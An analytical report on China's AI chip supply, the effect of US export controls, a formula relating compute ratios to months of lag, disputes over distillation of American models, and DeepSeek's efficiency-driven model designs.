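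Job advertisements hint at how far this has changed. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found one ByteDance post seeking engineers to speed up inference with Nvidia's software and another favouring applicants who knew Ascend and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese brand. Their "best guess" is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words. Z.ai boasted in its advertisement that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips, but the model has 16 billion parameters, perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as many as the labs' largest. This evidence is indirect, because job postings show which skills a company wants, not how many chips of each kind it has.

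Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the clearest exception. The company says it trained this model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips without a serious failure. Only about 48 billion parameters are active for any one token, and training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Meituan used 35 trillion tokens, so Cunningham estimates the run at

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

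Meituan hasn't named the chip, but it said it has less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests the Ascend 910B or a similar chip. Cunningham assumes the chips ran at 30 per cent of their rated speed, the rate Huawei has reported for its own training, and allows for time lost to breakdowns. On those assumptions, the run took about 33 days. Ten thousand H100s could do the same work in roughly a month, so Meituan needed about five domestic chips for each H100. Nobody outside the company has verified its account, but its figures are consistent with one another. LongCat-2.0 performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, well below the frontier.

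DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips mainly for inference. It adapted its V4 models to them, and Reuters reported that it also used them for some of the training. That could mean post-training, the later stage in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, because most of that work resembles inference. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been given about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to some 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but estimates that pre-training needs eight to ten Ascends for each GB300. Will DePue also found numerical traces in the weights of V4-Flash that suggest DeepSeek began training it on Blackwell chips.

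DeepSeek's next data centre, also in Inner Mongolia, would be much larger. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips there for inference and has no current plans to train on them. That would be half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on Huawei's production. By Cunningham's ratios, these 160,000 chips could do the work of about 50,000 GB300s in inference, or 16,000 to 20,000 in training.

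Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could complete the final training run of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about seven weeks, with a range of five weeks to five months. The same number of GB300s would take five days. A lab would want the chips for much longer than the final run, because that run may be a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model. So China probably could train a model of this class on its own chips, but a lab can't serve customers with chips it has reserved for training, and Huawei doesn't make enough for several labs to do both.

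### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls argue that they have sped up the rise of a Chinese chip industry. Beijing was already trying to build one. A 2017 state plan named hardware as a weakness in China's bid to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the government has put large sums into the industry. But until the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia held about 90 per cent of the market.

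The controls gave Chinese manufacturers customers who couldn't go elsewhere. SMIC used 68 per cent of its capacity in early 2023 and 94 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and it has been raising prices. Tom's Hardware credits the controls with most of this recovery. However, SMIC's results are only loosely related to AI processors. Its co-chief executive said the latest surge came mostly from supporting parts for AI data centres, such as power-management chips.

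Chinese regulators have also banned purchases of two Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to IFP, an American think tank. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, quotes industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. The controls may have started the switch, but if the observers are right, lifting them now would not undo it.

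People often cite two earlier cases as evidence that restrictions backfire. In the first, the United States blocked Intel in 2015 from supplying chips to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The next year China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast and used only Chinese-designed processors. But the ban can't have produced those processors, because Chinese engineers had been developing the line for about a decade and had built a supercomputer from an earlier version in 2011. The ban did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade by about two years, until its operators replaced Intel's accelerators with a Chinese design. Making TaihuLight's chips was also easier than what Huawei has to do now. TaihuLight needed only 40,960 processors, and in 2016 no factory in the world was using EUV machines for mass production. Huawei has to make more than a million chips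 a year on an older process than its competitors use.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone is a closer parallel. When it appeared in August 2023, teardowns showed that SMIC had made its processor on a 7-nanometre process, which surprised many people in Washington. SMIC had already made a simpler 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin before the October 2022 controls. Huawei went on to sell tens of millions of phones with such processors, so SMIC was mass-producing them. But a phone processor is small enough for most copies to work despite SMIC's defect rate, and it needs no HBM. An AI chip needs several times as much defect-free silicon, and it also needs HBM, which China was barely making in 2025. Three years after the Mate 60 Pro, SMIC's best process is still 7-nanometre class.

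The controls increase demand for Chinese chips, but they also take away the foreign factories, machines and memory that Chinese designers would otherwise use. Huawei's most powerful AI chip so far, the 910C, contained Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory, and its successor is slower partly because Huawei has had to rely on Chinese manufacturing. Without the controls, Huawei would probably make more and better AI chips, but its Chinese customers would have less reason to leave Nvidia.

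## Why is the gap in months when the gap in compute is so large?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only about six to eight months ahead. Both figures can be right because frontier developers add compute and improve their algorithms very quickly. At recent rates of progress, a developer with a seventh of the leader's resources is less than a year behind.

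### Turning a ratio into months

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computing. A fair comparison therefore uses effective compute, which is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose the leader has r times as much effective compute as the follower, and both increase theirs by a factor of g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = r. Solving for t and converting to months gives

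lag = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which are round numbers close to published estimates for language models. Effective compute then grows by a factor of g = 15 a year, and a leader with ten times the follower's effective compute is 12 × ln(10) / ln(15) = 12 × 2.30 / 2.71 = 10.2 months ahead.

The growth rates are uncertain, so it helps to try others. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite older figures showing that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every six months since 2010, and that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition had halved every nine months. Multiplying the two annual rates gives a g of about 10. If physical compute only doubled each year while algorithms still tripled in efficiency,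 g would be 6.

| Leader's effective compute, relative to the follower's | Lag if g = 15 | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 30 times | 15 months | 18 months | 23 months |

The lag grows much more slowly than the ratio. With g at 15, every doubling of the ratio adds about three months to the lag, so halving China's compute would set Chinese developers back about three months whether they started with a third of the American total or a thirtieth.

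A constant ratio also gives a constant lag, even though the absolute difference keeps growing. If the leader goes from 10 units to 150 and the follower from 1 to 15, the difference rises from 9 units to 135, but the lag stays at ten months. The lag grows only if the ratio grows. If American physical compute rose fivefold a year and Chinese physical compute fourfold, with the same algorithms on both sides, the lag would lengthen by only one month a year. If Chinese physical compute stopped growing, the lag would lengthen by seven months a year. The measured gap has shown no clear trend since early 2025, which suggests that Chinese developers have increased their effective compute nearly as fast as American ones.

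The formula assumes that effective compute alone determines how capable a model is. Using national totals for r also assumes that both sides have the same algorithms. If American labs kept each improvement secret for four months, their algorithms would be about 1.4 times as efficient as Chinese ones, and the lag would be a month and a half longer.

### The access effect and the performance effect

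Pilz, Heim and Brown offer a theory of why capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead. In their theory, hardware prices determine how many operations a developer can buy with a given budget, and algorithms determine how well the model produced by those operations performs. An improvement in either has two effects.

The access effect makes an existing level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets a developer get a better model for the same money. The leader benefits from this too, so falling costs don't close the gap by themselves. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor is the first to reach a new capability, a medium-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it. By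 then the large investor has more advanced capabilities. Similarly, a Chinese lab that matches GPT-5 has made progress but hasn't necessarily narrowed OpenAI's lead.

Export controls can weaken the hardware part of the access effect. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and has a fixed budget would reach the leader's starting level in about 19 months if it could buy the newest chips and use the newest algorithms. If it had to keep its old chips and rely on new algorithms alone, it would take 25 months. The leader moves further ahead in either case, because it also spends more each year.

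The theory allows for exceptions. Followers catch up when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. They can also seem to have caught up when a benchmark is saturated, even if performance can still improve. Leaders pull further ahead if they increase spending faster than everyone else or keep their algorithms secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. A leader that publishes a model's weights, however, lets others use it without paying to train it.

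### A test with Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful test because Will DePue estimated the size of its training cluster, at 4,500 Blackwell chips. Financial Express reports that he expected the run to take two to three months. If the chips ran at 35 per cent of their rated speed, as he assumed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each is rated at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a run of 75 days (6.5 million seconds) comes to

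4,500 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 6.5 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

If Moonshot trained mostly at 8 bits, where the chips are twice as fast, the total would be about 5 × 10^25 operations. When Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips, it measured 606 trillion operations per second for each GB200 and 1,648 trillion for each GB300. Those speeds would give K3 a similar total, between 1.8 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25.

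This calculation is partly circular. DePue derived the number of chips from the model's size and the amount of training data, so calculating compute from that number mostly recovers his own assumptions. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, but says that K3 uses 104.2 billion of its parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter for each token, 2.6 × 10^25 operations would be enough for about 42 trillion tokens. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion, so the estimate is at least plausible. The article also casts doubt on whether Moonshot had large GB200 systems, but the number of operations would be about the same on older chips.

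Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for American models. The highest is for xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 is a useful second comparison because it scored higher on Epoch's capability index. The formula requires models from the same date, but both came out about a year before K3, so the table also shows what the ratio would be if American training runs grew fivefold in that year.

| American model | Estimated operations | Ratio to K3 | Predicted lag |
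|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 | 4 months |
| GPT-5, plus a year's growth | 3.3 × 10^26 | 13 | 11 months |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 19 | 13 months |
| Grok 4, plus a year's growth | 2.5 × 10^27 | 96 | 20 months |

The two rows with a year's growth are the fairer test, and they predict a lag of 11 to 20 months. The measured gap in mid-2026 was six to eight months. If K3's developers trained it at 8 bits, the predictions fall by three months, and the lower one comes close to the measured gap.

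Testing the formula on an older Moonshot model removes the need to assume a year of growth. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-5, released three months earlier, took 16 times as many, so the formula predicts a lag of 12 months. But K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on Epoch's index, close to the 144.0 of the Gemini 2.5 Pro version that Google had released seven months earlier, so the formula again overstates the lag.

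It does better at explaining why the lag has stayed about the same. K3 took roughly six times as much compute as K2 Thinking, which Moonshot built on its K2 model from July 2025. Moonshot says K3's design turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Together, these make a gain of about 15 times, the same as the assumed growth at the frontier. The numbers are uncertain, so the exact match is luck, but they suggest that Moonshot was roughly keeping pace in the year to July 2026.

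Keeping pace will require many more chips. At fivefold growth, a successor in mid-2027 would need the equivalent of about 22,500 Blackwells for the same two to three months. The Information reports that Moonshot wants more Blackwells for a larger model, K4. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* says no single Chinese cloud provider could supply enough even for K3.

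### Why the prediction is too long

One reason is that the largest American training run did not produce the best American model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative. If they are even roughly right, the lag behind Grok 4's compute is a poor predictor of the lag behind the frontier, for which 11 months is a better prediction than 20.

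National totals give an even shorter lag. The United States has 72 per cent of the world's compute and China 10 per cent, so r is 7.2 and the formula gives just under nine months. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, and if that came to another 5 per cent of the world's total, the lag would be seven months. That agrees well with the measured gap, but only a fraction of a country's compute goes into final training runs. If an American lab put a tenth of its chips into its final run, and a Chinese lab with a seventh as many chips put in four tenths of its own, the American run would use less than twice as much compute.

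K3's cluster was equivalent to about 11,000 H100s, or 0.6 per cent of China's total. Even during a severe shortage, a lab can find that much compute for one important run and then have too little for other work. Asianet Newsable reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of K3's launch because it didn't have enough chips to serve them. Customers who wanted to run the model on large Chinese-made servers faced waits of up to six months. Benchmarks don't capture these shortages because they measure how good a model is, not how many people can use it.

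Chinese labs also seem to get more capability from each unit of compute than the formula assumes. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 reached the same score on Epoch's index with 4.0 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth as many. Saving that much compute through better algorithms would take nearly two years at a threefold improvement a year.

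Some of the saving may be DeepSeek's own engineering, and some may reflect training aimed at familiar benchmarks. A follower also has an easier task. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense, so it could spend less on experiments that might fail. Followers can also read published research, study open weights and hire people who have worked at other labs. Together, these advantages would have to be worth a 2.5-fold increase in compute to shorten a predicted lag of 11 months to the seven or so that analysts measure. Distillation is the most disputed of these advantages.

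### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can learn the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. With a closed model, the developer sees only text, so it sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. It can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

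Distillation is a common and legitimate way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and in February 2026 it told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways round its access restrictions. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of a campaign with 25,000 fake accounts, the largest yet against Claude.

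Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of training text. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they come to 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the data that K3 probably needed. They would cost only about half a million dollars at $15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot charges for K3's output. Distillation on this scale can't replace the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of words, but it can supply the later stages with expert examples that would otherwise take skilled people or a lot of trial and error to produce.

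When Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of acquiring restricted chips, he also alleged that it had built a platform for using American models undetected and had distilled Anthropic's models, specifically Fable, on a large scale to develop K3. The Next Web notes that he offered no evidence. He said the United States supports distillation for making smaller, more efficient models but objects to covert copying of proprietary technology. Fable could have contributed only to a limited extent, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, about a month before K3 came out, and K3's main training run must have been largely finished by then. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, or those of older Claude models earlier on.

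### What Chinese labs answer, and what outsiders can prove

Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek gave the most specific answer in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. It acknowledged that the web pages it used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text deliberately. The web is full of AI-written text, so any developer that trains on it will absorb some of a competitor's outputs.

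This makes distillation hard to prove from the finished model. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested two methods of detecting family resemblance, one comparing weights and the other behaviour. They used Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose origins are known: Nvidia built some on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and others on its own. For each Nemotron, they looked at the 100 models that behaved most like it. Qwen models made up 28 per cent of these for Nemotrons built on Qwen weights and still 20 per cent for those built on Nvidia's own, compared with 15 per cent of the whole catalogue.

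That last result could mean that Nvidia trained those models on text from Qwen, which it has documented doing in some cases. But Chang and colleagues warn that similar designs, data or training goals can produce the same resemblance. A Chinese model's resemblance to Claude is therefore weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have better evidence because they can see who uses their models and what they ask, but they have not published enough of their records for outsiders to check. They also have a commercial interest in alleging distillation.

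### What a student can learn

Experiments suggest that distillation works well for some skills and badly for others. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and problem-solving the models improved little or not at all unless the training examples closely resembled the test. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but little of its knowledge. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

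Reasoning transfers much better. For its R1 paper in January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then solved 73 per cent of the problems on a demanding American mathematics exam, compared with 80 per cent for R1 itself. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved only 47 per cent. The Qwen model was already strong before this training, so the examples may mostly have taught it to use what it already knew.

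Both results fit the view that a Chinese lab needs a lot of its own compute before distillation helps much. A follower also can't easily overtake the leader through distillation, since the teacher's answers only demonstrate what the teacher can do. The follower can't begin until it has access to the teacher, so a lab that depended on distillation would always be at least a few months behind, the time it takes to collect answers, train on them and release a model.

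### The defences of autumn 2026

Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning and show users only the answer or a short summary. The Information has reported that DeepSeek is having difficulty with this. Judging by the R1 experiment, hiding the reasoning should hinder distillation most in mathematics, programming and other fields where the steps matter.

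The defences have limits. A company that sells access to a model has to show customers the model's answers, and a distiller can buy access through resellers or spread its questions over thousands of accounts. It can also learn from answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check which answers are right. Data that Chinese labs have already collected remains useful, and they can distil one another's open-weight models, though those models are weaker.

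The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a perfect defence against distillation would widen the gap. If distillation provided all of the 2.5-fold advantage that shortens the lag from 11 months to seven, the defence would add four months. If distillation provided only a 1.6-fold advantage, the defence would add about two months, taking the gap to nine. Nine months is also the upper estimate that Tom's Hardware gives for the combined effect of the defences and the loss of rented chips.

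In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would restrict foreign companies from distilling American frontier models. White argues in *Eight Days in China* that this would harm American developers at least as much as Chinese labs, because many American companies now use the Chinese open models that benefit from distillation. Nvidia, for example, relies on Qwen. But American companies could keep using existing Chinese models, so the harm to them would depend on how much the restrictions weakened later ones.

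Models that Chinese labs begin training in 2027 should show how much the defences matter, but the defences' effect will be hard to separate from that of the November rule on rented chips, which took effect only weeks later. Zhipu has already postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware, so either the defences or the chip rule could cause a longer lag next year.

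## Do shortages push Chinese labs to design models differently?

Shortages have changed how Chinese labs move data between chips. The designs that save the most computing mostly did not originate from the shortages, and American labs use several of them too. DeepSeek is the best-documented case because it publishes detailed accounts of its models and has named some of the hardware limits behind its design choices.

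### Using a small part of a large model

A conventional, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model be very large while doing little arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In a typical layer, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one that handles every token.

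A router tends to send too much work to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. DeepSeek corrects this by slightly lowering the router's scores for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer parameters. The researchers work at DeepSeek, but the ratio follows almost directly from the number of parameters each model uses per token.

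A mixture-of-experts design does not save memory, because the chips must hold every expert in case a token needs it. It also adds communication, because each token's data has to travel to experts on different chips. A lab with too little memory or slow connections therefore loses part of the design's benefit.

DeepSeek's previous model, V2, combined mixture-of-experts with a new kind of attention. DeepSeek reported that V2 cost 42.5 per cent less to train than its older 67-billion-parameter dense model and could generate up to 5.76 times as much text in the same time.

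### A compressed memory of the text

To write each new token, a model draws on the earlier ones through a step called attention. Many attention heads work in parallel, each picking out different relationships in the text. For every earlier token, each head needs two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. The chips keep these lists in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the conversation, and the chips must read it again for every new token.

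DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short list per token in each layer, from which the model can work out the keys and values for all the heads. In V3 this list has 576 numbers. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up

576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

With ordinary attention, each of V3's 128 heads would need a key and a value of 128 numbers, so each token would take up

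2 × 128 × 128 × 61 × 2 ≈ 4 million bytes

V3 can handle a conversation of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The table shows how much memory that would take, using Zhao and colleagues' figures for the Meta and Alibaba models.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Conversations that fit in 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 with ordinary attention | 4,000 KB | 512 GB | None |
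| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 42 GB | 1 |
| V3 with compressed attention | 70 KB | 9 GB | 8 |

The H800, the chip that DeepSeek used for V3, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and in practice the model's parameters take up much of it. The fairest comparison for DeepSeek's method is with the Llama and Qwen models, in which groups of attention heads already share keys and values. DeepSeek's method needs five to seven times less memory for keys and values than those models do, which lets a lab serve more users with the same chips.

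Compression requires more arithmetic. In *GLM-5* (2026), engineers at Zhipu point out that when V3 writes text, each of its attention heads has to compare 576 numbers at a time, while a common alternative compares 128. They reduced the number of heads in their own model by a third.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

An H800 or H100 is rated to process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take up half the memory. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, so software must scale each table of numbers to fit the limited range they cover. A single very large number can then force many small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek scales the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so an outlier affects only its own group. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

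A second problem is that the chips keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add up many 8-bit products. In a DeepSeek test that added 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. After every 128 products, DeepSeek therefore moves the total to another part of the chip, which adds more precisely. In trials on smaller models, 8-bit training gave a prediction error within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

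### Working around the H800's connections

To comply with US rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between H800s in the same server from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, counting both directions. An H800 can therefore send 200 gigabytes per second to its neighbours, but only 50 to chips in other servers. With V3's experts spread over eight servers, DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computing. It reduced or hid the delay in four ways:

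1. It avoided tensor parallelism in training. This common technique splits a single multiplication across several chips, which then need very fast links to combine the results.
2. It limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crosses the slow network once per server, and the chips inside pass it on over their faster links.
3. It designed a schedule called DualPipe, which processes two batches of data together so that one can travel while the chips compute the other.
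4. It set aside up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and wrote low-level code to control them.

DeepSeek refined this approach for V4 by dividing the experts into small waves, so the chips can start on one wave while the data for the next is still arriving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional program, and that DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

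DeepSeek also calculates that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that bandwidth beyond this adds little. By this measure, an H800 running at its full 8-bit speed would need about 320 gigabytes per second. The H100's connection inside a server is fast enough, at 450 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia cut it to 200 for the H800 to comply with the export controls.

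### Reading less of a long text

Compressed attention makes each record smaller, but the model still processes every record for each new token. DeepSeek then added sparse attention, which uses a small network called an indexer that needs little compute. The indexer scores the earlier tokens and passes only the most relevant ones to the full attention step.

Zhipu adopted the method for GLM-5 and reports that it cuts the computing for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. It converted an existing model with 20 billion tokens of extra training, while DeepSeek had used 944 billion. Zhipu describes the method as "lossless by construction", but on four long-text tests, the sparse model did better on two, the same on one and worse on the other, where its score fell from 66.3 to 63.0. The indexer also takes computing, and according to the reference list of *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026),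 Zhipu's later GLM-5.2 shares one indexer among every four sparse-attention layers.

V4 combines compression with selection. Some layers merge small groups of tokens into single entries and read only the most relevant entries. Others merge much larger groups and read all the entries. Both kinds keep the latest tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek reports that, for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. If V3.2 stores about as much per token as V3, the cache shrinks from about 70 gigabytes to about seven.

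Xiaomi, better known for its phones, uses a simpler method. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model in which several layers in a row look at only the latest 128 tokens before one layer reads the whole text. Limiting layers this way can make a model much worse at handling long texts. When Zhipu simply alternated the two kinds of layer in a smaller model, the model's score on a long-text test fell from 75 to 45. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that a small learned correction lets its design match or beat full attention, in which every layer reads the whole text. Xiaomi took the form of that correction from gpt-oss, an open-weight model by OpenAI. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) acknowledges that achieving the savings in a live service took substantial further work.

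### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's best-known claim is that it trained V3 for $5.6 million. The figure covers the chip time for the final version of the model, at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for each H800:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Adapting the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
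| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the whole process took about 57 days. When DeepSeek published the total, it said that it excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries, the cost of serving users and the development of the R1 reasoning model, whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

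The excluded costs include experiments such as DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training. DeepSeek trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens twice, once in 8-bit and once at higher precision. Together the two runs used about 8 per cent as much computing as V3's pre-training, assuming the 155 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give for a similar model. If the final run was a fifth of all the computing that went into V3, the total would cost about $28 million at the same rental price. Buying 2,048 chips would cost about $37 million even at $18,000 each, the price per H100 equivalent in the Supermicro smuggling case.

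The number of chip hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to estimate that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million, and concludes that its design did not depart from known scaling laws. The reported hours also imply that each chip performed about 390 trillion operations per second, or 39 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, which is typical of a well-run cluster.

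Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), or 11 times as many chip hours as DeepSeek's V3. Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which cut operations per token almost tenfold. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, so each chip averaged some 330 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek's chips ran only slightly faster, although 8-bit arithmetic could in theory have doubled their speed. Slow connections and other overheads probably offset much of that gain.

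Training a model with few chip-hours also doesn't prove that a lab was short of chips. OpenAI trained its 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss in 2.1 million H100 hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), though that model is much smaller than V3.

### Did the controls cause these designs?

DeepSeek's engineers provide the best evidence that shortages pushed Chinese labs to design models differently. Zhao and colleagues attribute the H800 chip's slower links to "regulatory compliance" and list the design choices they made in response. They also built a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

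These statements show that the controls affected DeepSeek's work, but they do not show that DeepSeek would otherwise have chosen different designs. Comparing the H800 with the unrestricted H100 helps separate the two claims:

| Design | Resource it saves | Does an H100 have the same limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Arithmetic | Yes, it has the same speed |
| Compressed attention | Memory | Yes, it has the same 80 gigabytes |
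| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | Yes |
| Four-server limit and DualPipe | Time lost to traffic between servers | Yes, with the same network cards |
| No tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | No, its links are more than twice as fast |
| Sparse attention | Arithmetic on long texts | Yes |

Only one design clearly addresses a hardware constraint that the H100 does not have. Even the four-server limit, which Zhao and colleagues present as a response to the H800, would make sense on H100s, because it relies on the links inside a server being faster than the network between servers, and that difference is larger on the H100.

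Zhipu's engineers also state that DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads to suit the H800 and that it is "inappropriate for other hardware". When V3 writes text, each head performs 576 multiplications to compare tokens and 512 to combine their information, each followed by an addition. For every byte of cache that the chip reads, this comes to

(576 + 512) × 2 × 128 ÷ 1,152 ≈ 242 operations

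V3 keeps an H800's processor and memory almost equally busy, because the chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. But the H100 has the same ratio, and the design suits the H20 badly because that chip can perform only about 37 operations per byte. The H20 was the main chip that Nvidia could still sell for inference in China, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to choose a different design if it had been designing around export-compliant chips in general.

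Many of the underlying ideas are also older than the controls or came from the United States. Researchers at Google trained large mixture-of-experts models years before October 2022, and DeepSeek cites their work. Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3, although Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek was the first to use it for a large open model. V4 and GLM-5 use Muon, a training algorithm that American researchers published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted for large models.

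American labs with plenty of chips also choose these designs, because lower costs help any lab. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses about 4 per cent of its parameters for each token, compared with 5.5 per cent for V3, 3.7 per cent for Kimi K3 and 3.1 per cent for V4-Pro.

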